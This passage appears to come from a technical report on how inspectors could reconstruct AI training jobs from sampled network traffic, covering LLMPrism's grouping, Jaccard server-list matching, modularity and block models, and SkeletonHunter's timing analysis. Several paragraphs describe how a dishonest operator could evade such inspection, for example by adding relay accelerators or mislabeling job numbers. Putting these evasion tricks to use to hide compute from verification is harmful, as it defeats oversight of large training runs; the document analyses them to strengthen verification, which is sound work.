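One solution is to treat each group's tree as its own node in the graph. EPIC identifies both ends of every connection by an address and a connection number, and a central controller assigns each group its tree before the job starts. The inspector could learn exactly which accelerators form each group from the controller's records, but those belong to the operator. Without them, the inspector would have to group the connections entering a switch by their timing and volume. Adding gradients in the switch also reduces the traffic. In a group of eight, each accelerator sends 1.75 times the size of its gradients when using a ring, but sends them only once when a switch does the addition.

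Yuan and colleagues leave in-switch aggregation of the all-to-all exchanges in mixture-of-experts models to later work, because the irregular pattern of these exchanges would need more complex switch hardware.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, one group of accelerators, the trainers, updates the model, while a second group, the rollout workers, uses the current version to generate answers for training. The trainers' traffic looks like that of any other training job. The rollout workers run many independent copies of the model, each on its own small group of accelerators. The transfer of updated weights after one or more training steps links the trainers to the rollout workers.

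The transfer of new weights from trainers to rollout workers can be large. In *WeightBridge*, Jiang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) observed accelerators in a production workload waiting on it for up to 27 percent of the run time. Which machines exchange data depends on how each side splits the model. If both sides split it identically, each trainer sends to one matching rollout worker. If they split it differently, every rollout worker may need data from every trainer, and this traffic can cross rails. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer's own setup, in which the trainers send new weights to every accelerator of every rollout copy while training continues. In *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025), the trainers send weights to rollout workers in matching positions, and some of the rollout workers pass them on to others.

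No measured traffic matrix of a complete reinforcement-learning run appears to be public, so this pattern is based on descriptions of the software. The connecting traffic can also become faint. The method in *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) cuts the weight transfer by a factor of 32 to 54, and by up to about 100 after compression, without changing the result of training.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters at two bytes each, and a rollout copy occupies 64 accelerators. A full update sends each accelerator about 31 gigabytes, or about 760 samples if the tap keeps one packet in 10,000. If the update is compressed a hundredfold, only about eight samples remain, which is below the threshold of ten used to remove stray links in the earlier example. With those links removed, the run would look like one training job beside unrelated jobs serving a model.

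The weights may not travel over the backend network at all. *RLBoost* (2025) explains that on public clouds, rollout workers may be connected to the trainers only by the slower frontend network, even when both are in the same data center. An inspector who taps only the backend would see both groups of accelerators but miss the weight transfers that link them as one run.

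## Grouping accelerators by shared traffic

Traffic that stays on its rails reaches the taps as several unconnected pieces, so an inspector needs a method to reassemble each job's pieces. The most direct published test of such a method is the first stage of LLMPrism, which Jiang and colleagues built at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud. This stage needs only flow records and a list of which accelerator sits in which server. Later stages detect training steps and label the kind of parallelism behind each connection, but they rely on the first stage's groups, so a grouping error affects them all.

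### How LLMPrism groups accelerators

The software reads one minute of flow records and finds the connected components with a union-find structure, a standard way to track which items belong together. Each endpoint starts as its own group. Each endpoint stores a pointer, and following the pointers leads to one member that represents the whole group. For every flow record, the software looks up the representatives of the sender and the receiver. If they differ, it merges the two groups by pointing one representative at the other.

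The order of the records doesn't affect the groups, and neither do duplicates, because joining two endpoints a second time changes nothing. Traffic volume has no effect either, so a single stray flow, for instance through a storage server that two jobs share, is enough to merge the jobs into one group.

These groups reflect only traffic that crossed the network. To make up for the missing NVLink traffic, the software lists the servers in which each group has members and compares the lists. It measures the overlap between two lists A and B by their Jaccard similarity:

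J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity J of two groups' server lists is the number of servers on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. LLMPrism merges the groups only if J equals 1, meaning the lists are identical.

The method therefore assumes that groups occupying exactly the same servers belong to the same job. This assumption suits clusters that give each job whole servers, which is how Zabreyko and colleagues describe shared GPU clusters.

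### One job on four servers

In a hypothetical example, one job uses all 32 accelerators in four servers, A to D, and combines its gradients with one ring per rail. Accelerator 1 of server A (A1) sends to B1, B1 to C1, C1 to D1, and D1 back to A1. The other seven rails work the same way. If the software reads the records for rail 1 in the order below, the groups grow as follows.

| Flow | Groups on rail 1 afterwards |
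|---|---|
| A1 → B1 | {A1, B1}, {C1}, {D1} |
| C1 → D1 | {A1, B1}, {C1, D1} |
| B1 → C1 | {A1, B1, C1, D1} |
| D1 → A1 | {A1, B1, C1, D1} |

The other rails end up the same, which gives eight groups of four. Every group has the server list {A, B, C, D}, so J is 1 for every pair of groups, and the software merges all eight into a single job of 32 accelerators. This is correct, even though no tap recorded a packet passing between two rails.

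Real training software often produces rings like these. In *Symphony*, Jin, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain that communication libraries set up several parallel rings, each with its own NIC port, instead of one giant ring, to use all of a server's bandwidth. *DMuon-2* (2026), a paper on dividing an optimizer's work among accelerators, describes single-rail groups as usual in one form of data parallelism.

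There aren't always eight pieces. *Terabyte-Scale Analytics in the Blink of an Eye* (2025) describes an H100 cluster on which NCCL formed eight rings but had every two rings share two of each server's NICs. On four such servers, an inspector might find four groups of eight endpoints. NCCL can also let a ring change rails. By default, it tries to keep each ring on the same NIC in every server but allows different ones if that would be faster, according to *Environment Variables*, NVIDIA's reference page for the library. LLMPrism's method still works in these cases because the groups cover the same servers. If rings cross rails, the union-find pass may recover the whole job without the server lists.

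### The Huawei Cloud test

Jiang and colleagues ran the method on a cluster of 2,880 accelerators, where it found 19 jobs. They checked the result by hand with the company's internal tenants and claim 100 percent accuracy in their paper's introduction. They give no error counts for this step, such as how many accelerators the method put in the wrong job or left out.

Nineteen jobs is a small sample. If each job is an independent trial, getting all 19 right is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an error rate of 15 percent. The test also covered one cluster, whose users were willing to say what they were running and whose owner wanted the right answer. In an inspection, the people who could confirm the list of jobs may be the ones hiding a job.

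The seven-page paper appeared in the supplemental volume of a 2025 conference on dependable systems, and no larger test of the grouping step seems to have followed by mid-November 2026. Repeating the test on published training runs would be difficult. According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, accounts of large runs often omit or inconsistently report how the developers split the model, where they placed the accelerators and what network they used.

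A better test would need a trusted record of which accelerators communicated with each other. The tracing tool by Baydamirli and Unat could provide one on a cluster whose operator cooperates. It records transfers from inside the servers and can build communication matrices at the level of GPUs, processes or servers. It slowed an all-reduce by 1.3 percent on 128 GPUs and by less than 2 percent on 1,024 GPUs. A tester could run jobs of known size under the tool and compare its matrices with the groups reconstructed from the taps. The tool can't replace the taps in an inspection, because someone has to load it into each program, and that person already knows which job the program belongs to.

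### When two jobs share the same servers

Suppose two jobs now occupy servers A to D. Job X uses accelerators 1 to 4 in each server, and job Y uses accelerators 5 to 8. Each job has 16 accelerators and one ring per rail. The taps record the same eight rings as before, and all eight server lists are identical, so LLMPrism's method reports one job of 32 accelerators.

The same rings would also fit four jobs of eight accelerators or eight jobs of four. The server lists can't distinguish these cases, even if the records are complete.

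If the software mistakenly merged two 16-accelerator jobs into one job of 32, an honest operator could be falsely accused. Under the draft treaty's assumptions, the supposed job would need approval after less than four days, half the time either real job would take to reach the same threshold. A dishonest operator could claim that a real 32-accelerator job was two jobs of 16 that the software had merged, and the inspector would need other evidence, such as the timing of the transfers, to show otherwise.

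The error should be uncommon on platforms that rent out whole servers. A job of 16 accelerators would normally run on two full servers, where more of its traffic can use NVLink. A job that fits inside one server doesn't appear on the taps.

Shared NICs could cause a similar error in the union-find pass. NVIDIA warns that since version 2.28, NCCL's default NIC assignment may sometimes make accelerators from different communicators (groups of accelerators that the library connects for collectives) use the same NICs. If two communicators sharing a NIC belonged to different jobs on the same server, they would share an endpoint in the flow matrix, and the software would join the jobs before it compared any server lists.

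Large scale-up domains make false merging more likely. An NVL72 rack is a single domain of 18 servers with four accelerators each. Suppose a job fills four racks, 288 accelerators in all, and has a separate ring for each of the 72 positions in a rack. An inspector who grouped rings by the servers they connect would find 18 groups of four rings and report 18 jobs of 16 accelerators. Grouping by rack would correctly show one job. But it would also merge two jobs that each used half of every rack, and an operator has more reason to split a rack of 72 accelerators between jobs than a server of eight.

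### When the records miss a link

The flow records that Jiang and colleagues used were sometimes incomplete. Suppose servers A to D again run one job on 32 accelerators, and the inspector's records for rail 1 lack the flow from A1 to B1. The ring becomes a chain, B1–C1–D1–A1, but all four endpoints stay in one group. If the records also lack the flow from C1 to D1, the chain splits into two pairs, {A1, D1} and {B1, C1}. Their server lists no longer match those of the other seven rings, so the software reports three jobs of 28, two and two accelerators.

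A ring therefore survives one missing link but not two. If the records miss each link independently with probability q, the chance that a ring of n members stays whole is

(1 − q)ⁿ + n × q × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

The first term is the chance that no link is missing, and the second is the chance that exactly one is. With 128 members and q equal to 1 percent, the terms are 0.276 and 0.357, so the ring stays connected about 63 percent of the time. A job on eight-accelerator servers has eight such rings, and the software reports its size correctly only if all of them stay connected.

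| Accelerators in the job | Members per ring | One ring whole (1% missed) | All eight whole (1% missed) | All eight whole (0.1% missed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 99.7% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 256 | 32 | 96% | 72% | 99.6% |
| 1,024 | 128 | 63% | 2.6% | 94% |
| 4,096 | 512 | 3.6% | about 0 | 45% |

The largest jobs are the most likely to be split, and they are the ones a size limit is meant to catch. For the job of 1,024 accelerators at 1 percent, five rings would stay whole on average. The software would merge them into a job of 640 accelerators and report the other 384 as about seven smaller jobs. An inspector who looked only at the biggest job would underestimate the run by more than a third.

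The error-free result on Huawei Cloud gives a rough idea of how many links its records missed. If all 2,880 accelerators were busy and sat in eight-accelerator servers, the average job had about 152 accelerators and 19 members per ring. Missing 1 percent of links would then have caused an error in at least one of the 19 jobs in nine tests out of ten. The real loss was therefore probably lower, if the jobs used rings of this kind. Even at 0.1 percent, a job of 4,096 accelerators would be reconstructed incorrectly more than half the time.

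Some traffic patterns split more easily than others when links are missed. A chain, unlike a ring, splits if any one link is missed. Li and colleagues describe a 32-accelerator layout in which only pipeline traffic leaves the servers. It needs all 24 of its links, and if each has a 1 percent chance of being missed, the chance of recording all of them is 79 percent. At the same rate, a single tree of 128 members, which has 127 links, stays whole only 28 percent of the time.

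NCCL can also use a pair of trees. According to *Demystifying NCCL* (2025), no member is an inner node in both trees, and at most one is a leaf (an end point) in both. If both trees run over the same NICs, a break in one disconnects the group only if the other also breaks in a way that cuts off the same members.

Missing records are even less likely to break up jobs that combine data and pipeline parallelism. In the 512-accelerator job described earlier, every accelerator has two ring links and one or two pipeline links, so none drops out unless the records miss at least three links at once. If each link has a 1 percent chance of being missed, that would make the result wrong in roughly one window out of 7,500. However, if a high volume threshold removes the pipeline links, the software would report eight jobs of 64 accelerators, because the rings of one pipeline stage cover the same eight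 servers on every rail.

### Relaxing the match between server lists

One fix is to merge groups whose server lists are similar but not identical. In the example with two missing links, the list for the pair {A1, D1} contains two of the four servers on the other rings' lists, so the Jaccard similarity J is 0.5. A cut-off of 0.5 would put both pairs back into the job.

The same cut-off works less well for a long ring. If a ring of 128 members breaks into pieces of 100 and 28, J is 0.78 for the larger piece and 0.22 for the smaller one. The inspector could instead merge any group whose servers all appear on another group's list, which would recover both pieces. But this rule would also absorb a small, unrelated job that used spare accelerators in a few of the large job's servers.

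Lower cut-offs can merge separate jobs that share some of their servers. Suppose three jobs run on separate accelerators, and each uses a quarter of the accelerators in each of four servers. The first job uses servers A to D, the second B to E and the third C to F. The first and second jobs share three of the five servers they use between them, so J is 0.6, and the same is true of the second and third. The strict rule keeps the three jobs apart. A cut-off of 0.5 joins the first to the second and the second to the third, and so reports one job, although J is only 0.33 for the first and third.

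The strict rule has its own weakness, which a dishonest operator could exploit. In a run of 1,024 accelerators on 128 servers, the operator could add one extra accelerator to the ring on each rail, each in a different server outside the run. The extra accelerators would do no training and would only pass on the data they received. Each pair of server lists would then differ by two servers, with a J of 0.985, and the strict rule would split the run into eight jobs of 129 accelerators. This would require modified communication software and eight additional accelerators, less than 1 percent of the run.

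Lowering the cut-off means the operator needs more extra accelerators for the trick to work. To get below 0.95, it would need four per rail, or 32 in all. To get below 0.5, it would need 65 per rail, or 520 in all, which is half as many as the run itself uses.

The loosest rule merges any two groups that share a server, which amounts to treating each server as a single endpoint and adding up the traffic of its eight NICs. If all eight rings visit the servers in the same order, two neighboring servers appear unlinked only when the records miss all eight links between them. With a 1 percent chance of missing each link, the chance of missing all eight is one in 10¹⁶. The operator's extra accelerators would no longer help either, since the eight groups would still share 128 servers.

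This rule is safe only if no two jobs share a server, because otherwise a few small jobs could link half the building into one group. As a condition of the inspection, a regulator could require each server to run only one job while it sends traffic over the backend network. Platforms that already rent out whole servers would lose little. On NVL72 racks, the condition would have to apply to the entire rack, so a customer who needed 40 accelerators would leave 32 idle.

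### Recovering the missing links

The inspector can also miss fewer links by accepting a record from either end of a transfer when grouping accelerators. To measure volumes, the inspector counts only outgoing packets, but if grouping relied on those alone, each dead tap would remove a link. With records from both ends, a link between two neighbors in a ring disappears only if both their taps are dead. If 1 percent of taps are dead, a ring of 128 would then split in about 2 of 10,000 cases instead of 37 of 100. The only drawback is that the inspector has to keep the incoming records too.

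Longer windows help with losses that vary from minute to minute. NCCL fixes its ring and tree layouts when a group of accelerators first connects and reuses them for all later collectives, as *Demystifying NCCL* explains, so a link missed in one minute should appear in the next. If losses are independent from minute to minute, a link with a 1 percent chance of going missing in any minute has a 0.01 percent chance of being absent from a whole two-minute window, and a 128-member ring would split in fewer than one in 10,000 such windows. A longer window can't recover a link that is missing every minute, for example because its traffic runs on an untapped network plane.

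However, a longer window is more likely to include a change of jobs, which can merge the old job with the new one. If a set of servers runs one-hour jobs back to back, 1.7 percent of one-minute windows contain a changeover, compared with 17 percent of ten-minute windows. Moving a running job between servers, as the system by Zabreyko and colleagues does, can have the same effect if another job takes over the vacated server. An inspector can avoid most of these mergers by grouping each minute's traffic separately and rejoining two fragments only if they formed one group in the minutes before and after.

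Future networks may carry job labels in their packets. Jin and colleagues designed a switch that slows down the parts of a ring that have run ahead, which requires it to tell jobs apart. They note that the Ultra Ethernet specification, a new standard for AI networks, includes a field for a job number, which older networks lack. Their prototype puts the number in spare parts of the packet header. If operators labeled jobs truthfully, an inspector could separate two jobs on the same servers and match up the pieces of a broken ring without comparing server lists.

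The operator controls the software that writes the labels, though, and could give one run eight different numbers. The flow matrix would reveal this if accelerators with different numbers exchanged gigabytes in every step, but not if the operator gave each rail its own number, because the rails exchange data only over NVLink, which the matrix does not cover.

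## Community detection in noisy traffic graphs

A single stray flow can merge two jobs in LLMPrism's grouping step, and the published algorithm does not filter out weak links or shared machines. Some machines exchange data with every job. Storage servers hold the training data and receive checkpoints, the copies of a half-trained model that a job saves so that it can restart after a failure. Management servers start the jobs and collect their logs. Endpoints like these, with unusually many partners, are called hubs. If every job saves a checkpoint to the same storage server in the same minute, the inspector sees one job spanning the whole data center.

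Jiang and colleagues reduce the noise by analyzing only flows that use RoCE, a protocol for direct memory-to-memory transfers between servers. This leaves out most management traffic, which normally uses other protocols. Many clusters also keep storage traffic on the frontend network, away from the inspector's taps. But storage systems can use RoCE too, and some clusters attach storage to the same fast network as training.

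### Removing hubs and weak links

The simplest way to remove noise from machines that are not accelerators is to delete their rows and columns from the traffic matrix. The inspector needs a trustworthy list of which machines these are. An operator could hide accelerators by registering them as storage servers. It could also route the traffic between two halves of a run through a real storage server, so that deleting the server would make the run look like two separate runs.

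The inspector can also identify hubs from the graph itself. *Prism* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier Huawei Cloud system that groups virtual machines (software-defined computers that share physical servers) and discards any that exchange data with more than 100 others. The rule did little harm there, because 99.1 percent of the 3,062 machines in the study had fewer than 50 partners.

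A fixed limit on network partners works less well for training. No accelerator in the 512-accelerator job described earlier had more than nine, but direct exchange in the 128-expert job would give each accelerator up to 120, so a limit of 100 would delete the whole job. A better test is to remove the suspected hub and look at its former partners. The accelerators of an expert job still exchange data with each other and stay in one component, while the partners of a storage server split into separate jobs. If jobs write to several storage servers, the inspector has to remove all the suspected hubs at once.

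A volume threshold removes light management traffic but not checkpoints. A checkpoint of Llama 3 70B takes up 840 gigabytes if it stores 12 bytes per parameter (four for the parameter and four for each of the two numbers the optimizer keeps about it). The job's data-parallel traffic in one step is also 840 gigabytes, and it is far heavier per link than the job's pipeline traffic. Any threshold that removed the checkpoint would probably remove the pipeline traffic too.

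### Modularity

Filtering will miss some hubs and stray links. Community detection is a family of methods for finding groups of endpoints with many links inside them and few between them, so one stray link need not fuse two groups. The most common yardstick is modularity, which compares the links inside each group with the number expected by chance. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection* (2007), write it as

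Q = Σ [ l / L − (d / 2L)² ]

The sum runs over all the groups. L is the number of links in the whole graph, l is the number inside the group, and d is the sum of its members' link counts. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the group. The second is the share expected if links were placed at random while each endpoint kept the same number of links. Putting the whole graph in one group gives a score of 0, and no grouping can score above 1. Replacing link counts with bytes gives a weighted version.

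In the six-endpoint table, the ring carries 24 of the 32 gigabytes and the pair carries 8. Treating the ring and the pair as separate communities, which is the correct grouping, gives Q = (0.75 − 0.75²) + (0.25 − 0.25²) = 0.375. Splitting the ring into two pairs lowers Q to 0.28.

Brandes, Delling and colleagues proved in *Maximizing Modularity is hard* (2006) that finding the grouping with the highest modularity, Q, is NP-complete, so no known fast method always finds it. Practical programs use approximate methods. The Louvain method starts with every endpoint in its own group and moves endpoints one at a time into whichever neighboring group raises Q most. When no move helps, it treats each group as a single endpoint and starts again. The Leiden method adds a refinement step between rounds that prevents internally disconnected groups.

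Merging two groups changes the score by

ΔQ = w / L − d₁d₂ / (2L²)

where w is the number of links between them. If w is zero, the change is always negative, so maximizing modularity never merges groups that have no link between them. It therefore cannot reassemble a job that appears as eight separate rails. The inspector still has to compare server lists, or treat each server as one endpoint from the start.

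### Why modularity cuts a long ring

Suppose one job's n servers form a ring, with each server treated as one endpoint. The graph has n links. If the inspector's software cuts the ring into k equal arcs, each arc has n/k − 1 links inside it, and its members' link counts add up to 2n/k. The score is

Q = k × [ (n/k − 1) / n − (1/k)² ] = 1 − k/n − 1/k

The term k/n is the penalty for cutting links, and 1/k is the penalty for large groups. Their sum is smallest when k = √n. Fortunato and Barthélemy reach the same result for connected graphs in general, finding that the highest possible score for a graph with L links comes from about √L groups.

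A ring of 1,024 servers has its highest modularity, 0.94, when it is split into 32 groups of 32. The correct answer, one group, scores 0. A program that merges neighboring arcs step by step reaches the same 32 groups. Joining arcs of a and b servers raises modularity (ΔQ > 0) only if a × b is less than half the number of servers in the ring, here 512. Two arcs of 16 merge, since 16 × 16 is 256, but two arcs of 32 do not, since 32 × 32 is 1,024.

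Splitting one job into many is the error an inspector most needs to avoid. With eight H100s per server, the real job has 8,192 accelerators and would reach the draft treaty's banned level in about a day and a half, under the treaty's assumptions. Each of the 32 reported jobs would have 256 accelerators and take 46 days to reach that level. Weighting the links by traffic volume does not prevent the split, because every link in a ring carries the same amount.

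Other jobs in the building reduce the effect because they add links. In a graph of L equal links, the best arc length is √L, and a ring stays whole only if it has no more than 2√L members. With 10,000 links, rings of up to 200 endpoints stay whole, but larger jobs still break up, and a ring of 1,024 splits into about ten pieces.

Trees have the same problem. *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs* (2018) cites proofs that large trees have high modularity as long as no single node has a sizable share of the links. A tree treated as one community scores 0, so the high score must come from dividing it into several.

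The same paper notes that small changes in the links can alter the best grouping. In a ring, the cuts can start at any of 32 positions with an equal score, so the boundaries may shift from one minute to the next. Boundaries between real jobs would not shift, so movement is a sign to the inspector that the cuts may be false. *Accelerating Dynamic Graph Clustering on GPU Architectures with cuGraph* (2026) describes software that clusters a series of graphs together, using a version of modularity that spans several time windows. On a ring that never changes, this could hold the false cuts in place and make them look more like real boundaries.

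Maximizing modularity also splits jobs whose traffic forms a grid of rings and chains. If the ring links in the 512-accelerator job carry 13 times as much data as its pipeline links, the ratio for Llama 3 70B, grouping its 64 servers by pipeline stage gives a score of 0.81. Merging neighboring stages in pairs lowers the score to 0.72, so the job would be mistaken for eight jobs of 64 accelerators.

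### Why it merges small jobs

Maximizing modularity can also merge small groups that are distinct. Fortunato and Barthélemy give the example of 30 groups, each with five endpoints that all link to one another, joined in a ring by single links. The natural division into 30 groups has a modularity of 0.876, but merging neighboring groups in pairs raises it to 0.888. They call this the resolution limit. Two groups with one link between them, and one link each to the rest of the graph, merge if each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal links, where L is the total number of links in the graph.

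| Links in the graph | Longest ring left whole | Links below which a group may merge with a neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 71 |
| 100,000 | 632 | 224 |

*Identifying network communities with a high resolution* (2007) applies the resolution limit to measurement errors and finds that a single false link can make two small communities inseparable. *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015) reports that suitable link weights help, but they may not be enough here. Suppose one stray sampled packet, which scales up to 41 megabytes, joins two copies of the four-member ring from the six-endpoint table. By the formula for ΔQ, with bytes in place of link counts, the two rings merge once the whole matrix holds more than about 28 terabytes. Ten thousand accelerators that each send 6 gigabytes a minute produce 60 terabytes in one minute.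 Dropping links with fewer than ten samples before clustering would remove the stray link.

Many programs let the user multiply the second term of Q by a resolution factor. Lowering the factor gives larger groups, and at zero the method returns the connected components. With 10,000 equal links, keeping a ring of 1,024 whole takes a factor of about 0.04. At that setting, the stray packet would merge the two small rings once the matrix held about 1 terabyte, so no single setting suits both the largest and the smallest jobs.

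Fortunato and Barthélemy advise checking each group for smaller groups inside it, for example by maximizing modularity again within the group. This would separate their merged pairs, but it would be harmful for a training ring because it would cut each arc of 32 servers again.

### How cloud operators have clustered traffic

As of mid-November 2026, there appears to be no public test of community detection on AI cluster traffic. The closest work concerns ordinary cloud services. *Securing Public Clouds using Dynamic Communication Graphs*, by Mani, Hsieh and colleagues, builds graphs from regular summaries of every flow entering or leaving a virtual machine. Their later system, described in *Securing Public Cloud Networks with Efficient Role-based Micro-Segmentation*, uses flow logs to infer each endpoint's role so that security rules can limit what that endpoint may contact.

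Pang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *CloudCluster*, group virtual machines by clustering the matrix of traffic between them. They rescale the volumes, compress the matrix to fewer dimensions and then merge similar machines step by step. They report scores above 92 percent for both homogeneity, which is high when each group contains only one kind of machine, and completeness, which is high when all machines of one kind are in the same group.

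The result did not carry over to another cloud. *Prism* reports that on two Huawei Cloud datasets, CloudCluster's homogeneity was about 0.35 and 0.37 and its completeness about 0.75. The paper was comparing CloudCluster with its own system, but that system also had low homogeneity when it used traffic alone. Its completeness was at least 0.92, but its homogeneity was only 0.46, because machines with different functions contact the same gateways and proxies. Adding processor, disk and network measurements for each machine raised homogeneity to about 0.98. An inspector tapping the cables would not have the processor or disk measurements.

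These systems also have a different goal, which is to group machines that do the same kind of work, such as the copies of a database, whether or not the machines exchange data with each other. *Clustering processes using traffic data* (2025), a patent on a similar method, groups machines whose entries in the traffic matrix are alike. In the six-endpoint table, every endpoint sends to a different destination, so comparing destinations would put each endpoint in its own group. The approach suits mixture-of-experts traffic better. If 16 accelerators all exchange data directly, any two of them share 14 of the 16 destinations on their combined lists.

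### Block models

Stochastic block models are statistical models that group endpoints with similar roles. Each endpoint belongs to a block, and the chance of a link between two endpoints depends only on their blocks. Members of a block need not exchange data with each other, so a pipeline stage that sends only to the next stage can still be a block.

One way to choose the blocks is to find the grouping that describes the graph in the fewest bits. The description lists each endpoint's block, the number of links between each pair of blocks, and the links themselves. Cutting a ring into k equal groups saves about log₂ k bits per link, because each link has fewer possible positions, but adds about log₂ k bits per endpoint to record its group. A ring has as many links as endpoints, so these changes cancel, and the longer list of link counts between blocks makes a single group the shorter description.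 By this calculation, the ring of 1,024 servers takes about 10,700 bits as one block and about 12,000 as 32 blocks, so the block model keeps it as one block.

For the same reason, the block model gains nothing by separating two rings, even if no link joins them. An inspector would have to find the connected components first and use the model only inside them. Even then, it could not tell apart two long rings joined by a stray link. Jobs with denser traffic are easier to separate. An expert job with 120 partners per accelerator has 60 links per endpoint, so separating two such jobs saves far more bits than it adds.

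Grids fall in between. One rail of the 512-accelerator job has 120 links among 64 endpoints. Describing it takes about 650 bits as one block and about 640 as two blocks of four pipeline stages each. The difference is too small to rely on, and a program could easily split the job in two.

### Matching known patterns

Training traffic follows a few patterns that an inspector can look for directly. In a ring all-reduce, each member sends to one other member, so a low-traffic link to a second destination is suspect. If removing that link leaves two complete rings, they are probably separate jobs that a stray link had connected. If removing it breaks a ring, the link belongs to the job.

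A similar test separates pipeline links from noise. In the 512-accelerator job, eight parallel links join the rings of neighboring stages, while a stray flow would produce only one. A job that uses all eight accelerators in each server also usually repeats its links on every rail, provided the library visits the servers in the same order each time. A link that appears on only one of the eight rails is therefore more likely to be noise.

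A later stage of LLMPrism gives some evidence that this kind of rule works. It first labels each link as data-parallel or pipeline traffic, with some errors. It then relabels as data-parallel any link between two accelerators that other data-parallel links already connect. In one minute of records from five jobs of 1,024 accelerators, Jiang and colleagues found that this correction raised labeling accuracy from 96 to 100 percent. The software had already separated the jobs before this test, and nobody seems to have published a test of pattern matching for that separation.

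An operator who knows the rules can design a run to get around them. Two halves of a run could each form a complete ring and exchange gradients over a single link, which would look like a stray link between two jobs. If the operator also keeps traffic on that link low, the inspector's best chance of detecting the connection is to record every link removed as noise and check whether the same pairs of servers recur.

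## Timing as evidence of a single job

Comparing server lists fails when two jobs share the same servers, and matching traffic patterns fails when one thin link joins two halves of a run. Flow records also contain start times, which these methods don't use. The accelerators in one training job have to keep pace with one another, while separate jobs normally run independently. An inspector can therefore look for accelerators whose traffic rises and falls together, even if the taps record no traffic between them.

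### Why the members of a job keep pace

In ordinary (synchronous) training, no accelerator can start the next step until it has the combined gradients from the last one, and the all-reduce that combines them can't finish until the slowest member has sent its share. If one accelerator needs 33 seconds for a step that usually takes 30, that step takes 33 seconds for the whole job. All members' traffic therefore comes in bursts with the same period, and the delay between one member's burst and another's (the offset) stays nearly constant. The offset isn't always zero, because a later pipeline stage sends its data later in every step.

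This also applies to accelerators that never exchange data over the switches. In the 512-accelerator job, for example, NVLink connects the eight rails inside each server, so a stall on rail 1 delays the other seven almost immediately.

Rajasekaran, Ghobadi and Akella (2023) measured these rhythms in *CASSINI* on servers with one A100 chip each. A GPT-1 model using data parallelism on four servers sent almost nothing during the forward pass, then filled the network during the backward pass and all-reduce. A GPT-3 model that combined all three kinds of parallelism on eight servers sent six distinct bursts of traffic per step. In every case the pattern repeated from step to step as long as the training settings stayed the same.

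### How SkeletonHunter infers a job's structure

SkeletonHunter, the Alibaba Cloud monitoring system that Liu and colleagues built, uses this rhythm to work out how a customer has split up a model. It finds network faults by sending test messages between accelerators. To save effort, it tests only the pairs that exchange training data, but customers don't disclose which pairs those are.

The system starts with the throughput of each NIC, averaged over every second. In the published example, these averages peak at about 15 gigabits per second, although the true peaks are close to the NIC's full speed. The analysis needs no addresses, so an inspector could run it even when link encryption hides them. Sampling also does little harm, because a tap that keeps one packet in 10,000 would still collect about 46 packets per second at 15 gigabits per second, enough to tell a burst from a pause. One-second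 averages are too coarse for steps shorter than about two seconds, and the 60-second telemetry on the SAKURAONE cluster would be too coarse even for 30-second steps.

SkeletonHunter then applies a short-time Fourier transform, which cuts the series into short windows and calculates how strongly each frequency appears in each one. A burst every 30 seconds produces a peak at 1/30 hertz. Liu and colleagues also tried a wavelet transform and a discrete Fourier transform, but chose the short-time Fourier transform because it follows changes over time with the least computation.

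The system then groups NICs with similar frequency patterns by hierarchical clustering, which typically starts with each NIC in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. Each final group is meant to contain the NICs in the same position in different copies of the model. Their traffic is similar because the copies do the same work on different training examples.

Traffic alone can give untidy groups, so Liu and colleagues add what they know about training jobs. The groups should be as equal in size as possible, which the system achieves by minimizing the variance

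σ² = (1/k) × Σ (nᵢ − n̄)²

where k is the number of groups, nᵢ the size of group i and n̄ the average size. Two conditions restrict the choice:

- The average size, rounded to a whole number, must divide the job's total number of NICs.
- No group may contain two NICs from the same server, because the accelerators in a server normally work on the same copy of the model.

For the 512-accelerator job on 64 servers, these rules allow seven equal group sizes, the powers of two from 1 to 64, and we need the traffic to choose among them. If the clustering finds 64 groups of eight, the data-parallel degree is eight, so eight copies of the model are training in parallel. The tensor and pipeline degrees must then multiply to 512 / 8 = 64.

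The system orders the pipeline stages by when their groups burst, since the first stage always bursts before the second. If the 64 groups burst at eight different times, the job has eight stages and splits each layer eight ways.

### Why it can't find the boundary of a job

SkeletonHunter's controller receives information about every customer's training task, including which containers belong to it. The clustering therefore runs within a known job, and the formula takes as an input the total number of NICs, which is what an inspector is trying to find.

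Suppose an inspector applied the method to 1,024 NICs from two identical 512-NIC jobs running on separate servers. NICs in the same position would have the same frequency pattern in both jobs, so the clustering could put them together in 64 groups of 16. The groups would be equal in size, 16 divides 1,024, and no group would have two NICs from one server, so the method would report a single job with 16 copies of the model.

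Liu and colleagues do not report how often the system inferred a job's structure correctly. Their published accuracy figures are for detecting network failures. The system monitors more than 40,000 endpoints in about 2,000 concurrent tasks, and in six months it found 4,816 network failures, with a precision of 98.2 percent (the share of its alarms that were real) and a recall of 99.3 percent (the share of real failures it caught).

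The high recall is only indirect evidence that the inferred structure was right. A monitor that left out many important links would probably miss failures, but a broken NIC disturbs all its links, so the monitor could catch it even while testing several wrong pairs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the inference can fail when customers start containers only for debugging or use a new kind of parallelism. Outsiders can't yet check the inference, because the SkeletonHunter project page lists the code as awaiting internal review, and the sample data it describes has the fields of the test messages, not the throughput series that the clustering needs.

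### How LLMPrism finds training steps

LLMPrism, by Jiang and colleagues, works from flow records, so it can follow individual pairs of accelerators. After grouping accelerators into jobs, it divides each pair's traffic into training steps by measuring the gaps between successive flows. For example, a pair might send four flows 0.2 seconds apart, pause for 25 seconds, and send four more. The long gap marks the boundary between two steps.

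The software finds such gaps without a fixed cut-off by using Bayesian online change-point detection. After each flow, this method updates the probability that the pattern of gaps has just changed. When the probability exceeds 0.95, the software records a boundary.

The software then labels each pair by the sizes of its flows. Pipeline transfers within a step tend to have one size, while data-parallel transfers are large and usually break up into flows of several sizes. The software counts the distinct sizes in each step. If the most common count is one, it labels the pair as pipeline traffic, and otherwise as data-parallel.

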